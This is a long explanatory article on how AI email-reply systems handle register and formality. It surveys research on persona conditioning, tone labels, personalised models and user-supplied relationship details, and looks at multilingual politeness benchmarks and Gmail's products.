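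Shay and colleagues suggest that people who use the suggested replies may therefore come across as slightly less authoritative. A single polite register for everyone would produce this pattern, because it is closest to how people write to their superiors. But the pattern could also arise if employees answer superiors with more short acknowledgements, which are what Gmail offers. The similarity scores measure meaning more than formality, which the researchers left for future work, so the result is only weak evidence of a register problem.

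The researchers ran the same comparison on a 2022 version of GPT-3, asking it only to write a response to each email. Its first sentences were about as long as people's (9.5 words against 9.8), and its tone was less positive than Gmail's. Its similarity to human replies was 0.31, an improvement but still low. The emails come from one company's offices more than 20 years ago, although two of the researchers checked a sample of the replies and found outdated language in no more than 7%.

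### Whether language models can judge register

Today's assistants can read the whole thread, including the greetings that Smart Reply deleted, so the relationship, P(r|x), is often much less uncertain. They still need the right P(y|x, r) to choose appropriate wording once the relationship is clear.

When the context gives no guidance, the models tend to write formally. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured features such as long words, Latin-based vocabulary and nouns made from verbs. With a neutral context, models wrote much as they did for news and school settings, rather than somewhere between formal and casual. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that edits by models also made personal essays more formal, especially when the models had to complete or expand the text. An assistant does much the same thing when it drafts a full email from a short instruction. The typical error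 has therefore changed from being too familiar, as in "thanks hon!", to being too formal, even in messages to friends.

Models adjust their wording to information about people, but their formality doesn't always follow a person's status. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) told models the role of the person asking a librarian for help. The models used "dear" most for graduate students and preferred "regards" for people of higher status, but faculty ranked only in the middle for formality. The models may associate certain phrases with certain roles without ranking the roles consistently, which is a simpler explanation than the sophisticated strategy the paper describes.

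Languages that mark register in their grammar are a stricter test, because a writer can't fall back on a neutral form. In Javanese, "me" is *kula* when speaking to a boss or parent and *aku* when speaking to a friend, according to *LoraxBench* (2025). Bangla has three words for "you": *apni* for elders, people in authority and strangers; *tumi* for peers or for politely addressing someone younger; and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children.

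*BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on short scenes in Bangla that described the people, the setting and the purpose of the conversation, and asked which form of address was right. The models' accuracy ranged from 46% to 81%, compared with about 35% for guessing. Most of them were too polite far more often than too familiar. Their errors were concentrated in informal settings and in scenes where an older person addresses a younger one, and they did better when someone was addressing an elder. The scenes included the relationship, so missing information can't explain these mistakes. The researchers suspect that the models learned from mostly formal Bangla texts.

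The models were also overconfident. Native speakers accepted two forms in 157 of the 590 scenes that tested words for "you". In those scenes, five of the six models whose probabilities the researchers could see typically put almost all the probability on one form, just as they did when only one was right. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A model may use the wrong register even when told which one to use. In Korean, speech levels appear mainly in verb endings. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six, two of which are falling out of use. In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) told 11 models which of three levels to use when answering drivers' questions: formal *hapsyo*, the polite but less formal *haeyo*, or casual *hae*. The models were generally polite when required, but often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*.

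Models that graded the answers made the same mistake. Their verdicts on speech level agreed with those of human annotators 69% of the time, and adding a simple program that checks verb endings raised this to 94%. A company that tests its assistant's register with a language model alone could therefore miss errors. The program works because Korean marks register in its verb endings, and English has no equivalent endings to check.

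Some of the evidence needed to judge politeness isn't in the text. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a model that labelled politeness strategies matched the researchers on 91% of 43 clear examples, but matched human labels on only 70% of 135 comments about other people's performances. It recognised one of 14 indirect criticisms. The people who labelled these comments knew what the speaker privately thought, so they could tell that "It was interesting" meant the performance was poor, but the model saw only the comment. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models reproduce the surface signs of politeness but don't apply its norms reliably across cultures.

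The harm done by the wrong tone is harder to estimate. In *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026), 121 employees at six companies sent work emails for three weeks, some written unaided, some made playful by GPT-5 and some made professional by GPT-5. Across 16,880 emails, the playful versions were more positive and the professional ones less positive, but neither tone directly changed how often recipients opened or answered the emails. The experiment compared the tones overall and did not look for messages whose tone was wrong for a particular reader. People also tend to answer work email because they have to, so a reply that is too familiar might lower a manager's opinion of the sender without changing whether the manager writes back.

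## Conditioning replies on the relationship and the writer's style

Conditioning means giving a model extra information that its replies then depend on, such as who sent the message. With that information, the model doesn't have to average over everyone who might have sent the message. If "Are you free at three?" comes from a manager, the model can rank "Yes, I am available at three" first, because that is what people most often say to managers.

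The relationship, r, is one thing a model can use. The writer, w, also matters, because one employee may say "Yep" to a manager who would find it rude from another. But a model that knows only the writer still averages over all the people that writer deals with:

P(y|x, w) = Σ P(r|x, w) × P(y|x, r, w), with the sum running over the writer's relationships

A suggestion can therefore sound exactly like the user and still be wrong for the recipient. Most of the methods below condition on the writer, and few on the relationship.

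### A learned vector for each person

Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), who also proposed mutual-information scoring, built an early model that conditions its replies on the people talking. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, they pointed out that an ordinary network gives something like the consensus answer of everyone in its training data. The ordinary network they trained answered "Where do you live now?" with Los Angeles and "In which city do you live now?" with Madrid.

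At each word, their LSTM also takes in a vector for the person whose replies it is imitating. The vector starts as random numbers, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the network. Nobody has to label anyone's age or dialect, since people who write similar replies end up with similar vectors. If two people both sound British and one has mentioned living in the UK, the network may generate a reply in which the other claims to live there too. That is a reasonable guess for a chatbot, but in an email it could put a false statement under the user's name.

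A second version also uses a vector for the addressee:

V = tanh(W₁vᵢ + W₂vⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the writer's vector, vⱼ is the addressee's, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The formula has no term specific to the pair. The addressee's vector shifts the sum the same way whoever is writing, although the same person may be one writer's manager and another's sister. The later layers of the network could learn such differences, but only from enough examples.

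After training the network on film subtitles, Li and colleagues tested the addressee version on scripts from the television comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, which gave them 13 characters and 69,565 lines. Adding the writer's vector lowered perplexity from 27.3 to 25.4, and adding the addressee's lowered it slightly more, to 25.0. Word overlap with the real lines (BLEU) rose from 1.60 to 1.82 and then to 1.83. They suspected that they had too little data to capture how pairs of characters talk.

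The sample replies support that. When Emily asked "Do you love me?", the network answered "Of course, I love you, Emily" both as Sheldon and as Penny. As Chandler, it told Monica, Rachel and Ross that he loved them, and told Monica that he wanted to marry her. The network had learned to use the addressee's name, but it told almost everyone "I love you", which had also been an embarrassing reply from Google's prototype.

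The method also needs a lot of text from each person. A larger test on Twitter used only the writer's vector, and each of its 74,003 users had at least 60 exchanges in the training data. A new contact, with no exchanges in that data, would have no vector.

### Labels for tone and style

A label is much easier to supply. The program adds a word such as "formal" or "friendly" to the model's input to set the tone. Several commercial email tools let the user pick a tone from a list. When Yao and colleagues had eight people try such tools, seven found the categories too rigid or not expressive enough. One participant wanted an informal introduction and a more formal justification in the same email, which a single label can't provide. Models also misapply labels, as they did with the Korean speech levels.

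What the label describes also matters. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had language models rewrite messages to chatbots in the voices of invented people. They gave the rewriting model four kinds of description for the same 800 messages, and another model judged the results.

| Description of the person | Length in words | Rewrites in the person's style | Rewrites that kept the request |
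|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Short biography | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| Biography with notes on writing style | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| Itemised profile of background and writing habits | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

Describing how a person types, including capitals, punctuation, abbreviations and sign-offs, changed how the text read a great deal, while saying who the person is hardly changed it. The longest description, which was itemised, did best, but it also contained the most information, so this result doesn't show that itemising helps. When Doan and colleagues matched the descriptions for content and length, the itemised form conveyed style no better but kept the request more often.

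The experiment also shows two risks for email. The rewrites used emoji and other style markers more often than real users do, until a limit of two markers per message made them more natural. Some rewrites also changed the content. In the full collection of 1.24 million conversations, a stricter check found that only about three in four rewritten messages made exactly the same request as the original, though nearly all kept its core. An invented aside does little harm in a question to a chatbot, but in an email the user would be responsible for it.

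### Mixing a personal model with a general one

Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence as the user types, learns each user's habits from their sent mail. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee et al., 2019) describes a large network shared by all users and a small model for each user. The small model, an n-gram model, predicts the next word by counting what has followed the last few words in that user's emails from recent months. If those words have not appeared together in the emails, the model uses a shorter sequence.

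At each word the program mixes the two predictions:

P_final = α × P_personal + (1 − α) × P_global

This α sets the weight of the personal model and is unrelated to Gmail's bonus for common replies. In an invented example, a user has typed "Y". The general model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.20 and "Yep" 0.05, while the personal model gives "Yes" 0.10 and "Yep" 0.40. With α at 0.4, "Yes" scores 0.16 and "Yep" scores 0.19, so the user's habitual "Yep" ranks first.

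The engineers tried 11 settings on real users' emails, and a setting of 0.4 most often matched what people went on to type. Relying entirely on the personal model did worse because it is weaker than the large network at making general predictions. After the launch, the click rate rose by about 6% and the exact-match rate by about 10%, both in relative terms. If users had been accepting 10 suggestions in 100, they would now accept about 10.6. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error or absolute click rates.

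The paper's example concerns vocabulary rather than tone. After "Will this work for sm", the general model suggested "small group?", the personal model suggested "smartcompose." and a mixture of the two suggested "smartcompose?". Knowing a user's project names could account for much of the gain from personalization.

The personal model also averages over recipients because it learns from all of the user's sent mail, so it would favour "Yep" even when the user writes to the bank. The general model receives the subject, the previous email, the date and time, and the user's region, but neither model receives the recipient's identity. Google also removed greetings, sign-offs and quoted messages from the general model's data, as it had for Smart Reply.

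### Training on a user's mail, or showing it in the prompt

Fine-tuning goes further than mixing because it adjusts a whole language model to one person's writing. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) did this for email in *Panza*, using a limited number of messages and modest hardware that a user could own. They also studied retrieval, in which a program finds relevant past emails and adds them to the prompt. But a model trained on all of someone's mail, with no information about who received each message, learns an average of their style across recipients, as Smart Compose's personal model does.

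Retrieval alone needs no training. The program can put the user's last few emails to the same person into a large language model's prompt, before the new message. Those emails show which greeting the user chooses and whether the two of them joke, so no one has to name the relationship.

The method depends on how well a model can imitate a writer from a few samples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested this with writing by more than 400 people and over 40,000 generated texts per model, using software to check, among other things, whether each text could pass as the work of the person it imitated. The models came close to matching the writers in news and email but struggled with informal blogs and forums. Emails to friends probably have more in common with forum posts than with work emails, so imitation may be weakest where a stiff reply is most noticeable. Newer models may do better.

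The closest test of conditioning on a particular recipient is *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (Hong and Li, 2026). Its system, TRACE, predicts how a writer will reply to a regular contact. It guides a language model with the writer's usual vocabulary, the wording they use with that contact and an estimate of how their style is changing. It updates its estimates when the real reply arrives.

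All four main versions of TRACE beat both the plain model and ordinary retrieval on 216 emails from eight Enron employees, with replies that on average overlapped more with the real ones and were closer to their style. But when Hong and Li tested the parts of the system separately, the results were mixed, and no part gave a statistically reliable improvement in style. Better forecasts of a writer's style didn't consistently lead to better replies. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. It does show that estimating how someone writes to a contact is easier than getting a model to write that way.

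### Asking the user

The user usually knows the relationship, so a program can let the user describe it. PersonaMail, which Yao and colleagues built, starts with a short description of what the email is for. The user then describes factors such as familiarity and difference in status by choosing an option or adding a remark. One possible answer is "We are familiar, but not close enough to discuss personal matters." The system writes a draft and splits it into parts, such as the greeting and the justification, so that the user can change the tone of one part at a time. Users can save the settings for a type of recipient, such as a senior academic mentor, and reuse them for the next recipient of that type.

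In the evaluation, 16 people wrote one email with Google's Gemini chatbot and Gmail, then three with PersonaMail. Both systems used the same language model. Participants rated PersonaMail's first drafts 5.81 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.31 for Gemini's. After editing, the averages were 6.94 for PersonaMail and 6.12 for Gemini.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 1.5 points. A rough calculation from the published spreads, treating the two sets of ratings as independent, gives a margin of about 0.75 either way. The design is a bigger problem:

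- Everyone used Gemini first, so PersonaMail had the benefit of any practice. Yao and colleagues chose this order because seeing PersonaMail's questions might have improved people's instructions to Gemini. If so, a printed checklist might provide some of the same benefit.
- Participants rated their own emails and knew which system had written them. No recipient judged the tone.
- Most were students or people early in their careers, aged 23 to 32.

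The first PersonaMail email took about 17 minutes 51 seconds, against 15 minutes 24 seconds with Gemini. Later PersonaMail emails averaged 8 minutes 55 seconds, but the tasks were deliberately similar and nobody wrote a second or third email with Gemini, so the study can't separate the effect of the saved settings from that of practice. It shows that people can answer the questions and like the drafts, but not that the emails suited their recipients better.

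Users can also say what they want the reply to contain. In *Content-Driven Local Response*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 126 people each answer nine invented emails on their own phones, three by each of three methods: typing unaided, asking a model for a whole draft, or tapping individual sentences in the incoming email and answering those. For each tapped sentence, the program offered two accepting, two declining and two neutral replies. Participants were briefed on what facts to convey, but the model wasn't given the briefing.

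| Measure | Typing unaided | Whole draft | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 3.20 minutes | 2.03 minutes | 2.95 minutes |
| Replies missing a key fact | 13% | 18% | 23% |
| Average length | 303 characters | 536 characters | 483 characters |
| Similarity between people's replies, from 0 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

When people let the model write the whole reply without any input, 49% of the replies missed a key fact. They sent 77.8% of the whole drafts unedited, so a wrong guess about tone would usually reach the recipient too. Participants may have been less careful than with real mail, since no one was actually waiting for a reply.

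In September 2026, Google began rolling out a way for Workspace users to save lasting preferences for style and tone that apply in Gemini's side panel in Gmail, according to Collab365's *Google spreads Gemini custom instructions across Gmail Sheets Slides Drive and Chat*. One set of instructions covers several Google apps, so a user who wants warmth for some readers and brevity for others would have to specify that in the instructions.

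### What the products condition on

Google announced personalised replies for Gmail in 2025. According to 9to5Google's *Gmail getting personalized smart replies as Google Vids adds AI avatars*, they can copy the user's usual greetings, formality and length, and take facts from past emails and Google Drive files. In May 2026, Google announced that Help me write could also match the tone and style of the user's own emails (Google, 2026). Android Authority's *Google opens its smartest Gmail writing feature to basically everyone* (2026) lists business, education and paying individual accounts among those eligible.

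These descriptions cover the writer, but not whether Gmail gives more weight to emails the user has sent to the same person. According to Storyboard18, Suggested Replies use the conversation's context to match the user's style and tone. That would help in a long thread that contains the user's own messages, but not with the first reply to someone new.

Apple's personalised Smart Reply also conditions on the writer, while the conversations that Microsoft's Copilot reads in Outlook may include clues to the relationship.

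Google Messages may take a different approach if Google releases the tone-matching option that Schenck and AssembleDebug found in the app's code in November 2026. A text conversation usually holds everything two people have sent each other, so matching its tone would almost automatically condition replies on the relationship. It isn't clear from the code whether the feature would also imitate the user's style.

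The most direct field results come from Smart Compose. People accept more of its short completions when it is adapted to their habits, but these results are weak evidence about full drafts and don't measure whether the tone suits the recipient.

### Objections to personal replies

Gmail's personalised replies require users to let Gemini read their email and scan their files, as Android Authority noted. Panza avoids this by training and running on the user's machine. But personal settings can be more revealing than emails. Yao and colleagues warn that PersonaMail's records could show whom a user fears or wants to impress, which would help a fraudster. They recommend encryption and letting users review and delete what the system stores. Keeping the data on the user's machine doesn't prevent imitation, though. Nicolicioiu and colleagues warn that a few writing samples are enough to build a cheap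 model of someone's style, and anyone who has received a few emails from that person has them.

**Too few messages per recipient.** Most people have written only a handful of emails to most of their contacts. A standard statistical remedy is to blend what the program knows about the recipient with what it knows about the writer:

estimate = (n × s + k × g) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of past messages to this person, s is the share of them that were casual, g is the casual share of all the user's mail, and k controls how much g counts. Suppose 20% of a user's mail is casual and k is 10. After two messages to a new colleague, both casual, the estimate is 33%. After 30 casual messages, it is 80%. PersonaMail's saved settings are similar in that they apply what worked with one mentor to the next, which can fail if the new mentor is different.

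Conditioning on a wrong guess about the relationship can be worse than averaging over relationships. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a casual reply to a manager is 20 times as bad as a neutral reply to a friend. If the program is 90% sure the sender is a friend, the expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for the casual reply and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the neutral one. The casual reply is better only if the program is more than about 95% sure. A cautious system would therefore keep suggesting "Yes", so uncertainty about register leads back to generic replies. Showing one casual and one neutral suggestion avoids some of this by letting the user choose. Google was also cautious about guessing gender. Smart Compose had suggested "him" for an investor and "her" for a nurse, so the engineers removed every suggestion with a gendered pronoun.

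**Copying bad habits.** Someone who apologises too much to senior colleagues may get a program that writes the apologies for them, which makes the habit quicker and harder to notice. Yao and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that the program should occasionally ask users to reconsider what it has learned. But without personal information, people's emails move towards the model's own habits, as the Japanese and American employees' emails did. Several corrections that PersonaMail's users saved, such as "don't be too humble" and "remove the pleasantries", pushed the drafts away from those habits.

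**Imitated warmth.** Recipients may feel cheated if a kind message turns out to be automatic. Zindulka and colleagues summarise an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2022) in which trust in the writer fell when recipients were told that AI was involved, though what people said about AI didn't always match how they reacted. A reply in the user's own voice is less likely to arouse suspicion, but it could feel like a greater deception if the recipient finds out. Most of the evidence comes from strangers or routine work email, whereas a close friend has more to compare the message with and more reason to mind that AI was involved.

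### Whether a personal reply is also less bland

Knowing the writer should make suggestions less bland. In the landlord example, "Thanks!" ranked first because tenants as a group word the useful answer in 100 different ways, but any one tenant uses only a few of them. If knowing this tenant's habits leaves only five wordings, each has a probability of 0.14, well above the 0.06 for "Thanks!" Earlier emails in the thread mainly help the program predict what the tenant means, and the tenant's style helps it predict the wording. A program with both needs mutual-information scoring less.

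The opposite can also happen. If a tenant answers nearly everything with "Thanks!", a faithful personal model will suggest it even more often.

A reply can also be highly personal and completely generic. Suppose a user often writes "Ta muchly!", which almost nobody else does. Its probability is 0.00001 across all mail, 0.05 in this user's mail and 0.06 when this user answers the landlord. The ratio that mutual-information scoring uses then splits into two parts:

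P(y|x, w) / P(y) = [P(y|w) / P(y)] × [P(y|x, w) / P(y|w)]

The left-hand side is 6,000. The first bracket, which measures how typical the reply is of the writer, is 5,000. The second, which measures how well the reply fits this message, is only 1.2, the same as for "Thanks!" in the original example. A program that conditions on the writer but still divides by everyone's P(y) would therefore strongly favour a catchphrase, so it needs to divide by P(y|w) instead.

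Li and colleagues avoided this problem because their reverse model estimates the message from the reply without knowing the writer, and "Ta muchly!" gives little information about the message, no matter who sends it. They also ran the experiment that best separates the two effects, testing the writer's vector with and without mutual-information scoring. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Test data | Model | Ranking by likelihood | With mutual information |
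|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | No writer's vector | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| Twitter | With writer's vector | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Television scripts | No writer's vector | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| Television scripts | With writer's vector | 1.82 | 1.90 |

Each remedy still helped when the other was present, so they aren't substitutes. Li and colleagues concluded that the vector makes replies less bland, leaving less blandness for mutual information to correct. Their figures support this only weakly. They report that the vector raised the Twitter BLEU score by 21.7% under likelihood and 11.7% with mutual information, but the scores in their table give 17.7% with mutual information. In points, the gain was larger with mutual information (0.25 against 0.20). A higher BLEU score also doesn't show whether a reply is more specific or merely uses the writer's favourite words.

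In the sample replies, the ordinary network's answer to "What company do you work for?" was "I work for a company." With the vectors of ten randomly chosen users, the replies mentioned retail, a café and a gas station, but the reply for one user was still "I work for a company."

PersonaFactory provides evidence that a model can match a user's register more closely while varying its style less. Doan and colleagues trained one version of a model on replies written with a description of the user and another on replies written without one. They then sent each version 300 requests, each worded in the styles of 12 invented people. The version trained without descriptions followed the user's formality more closely (correlation 0.51 against 0.37), but its 12 replies to each request were more alike in style (diversity score 0.187 against 0.293). In a separate comparison, training on PersonaFactory's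 conversations instead of the originals improved both measures, while the content of the replies stayed about as stable as before. The extra variety was therefore mostly in style, which wouldn't make a generic answer more specific.

The phone study separates the two faults in the opposite way, because participants could supply content but the program had no information about their style. About half of the complaints about whole drafts were about getting the model to include particular facts. With the sentence-by-sentence method, people rarely mentioned that problem and mostly complained about tone. One participant found a reply too wordy for an informal email, and another found theirs "slightly too formal and professional". The replies were also still more alike than those people typed themselves, especially when participants had the model polish the finished email (similarity of 0.75, against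 0.68 without polishing).

A cleaner test for email would have a model answer the same incoming email twice, once with the user's own past messages in the prompt and once with another person's. If the replies became equally specific in both cases, that gain would come from having examples of human writing in the prompt, and only the remaining difference in style could be credited to knowing the user. Repeating the test with the user's messages to a different recipient would show how much the relationship adds.
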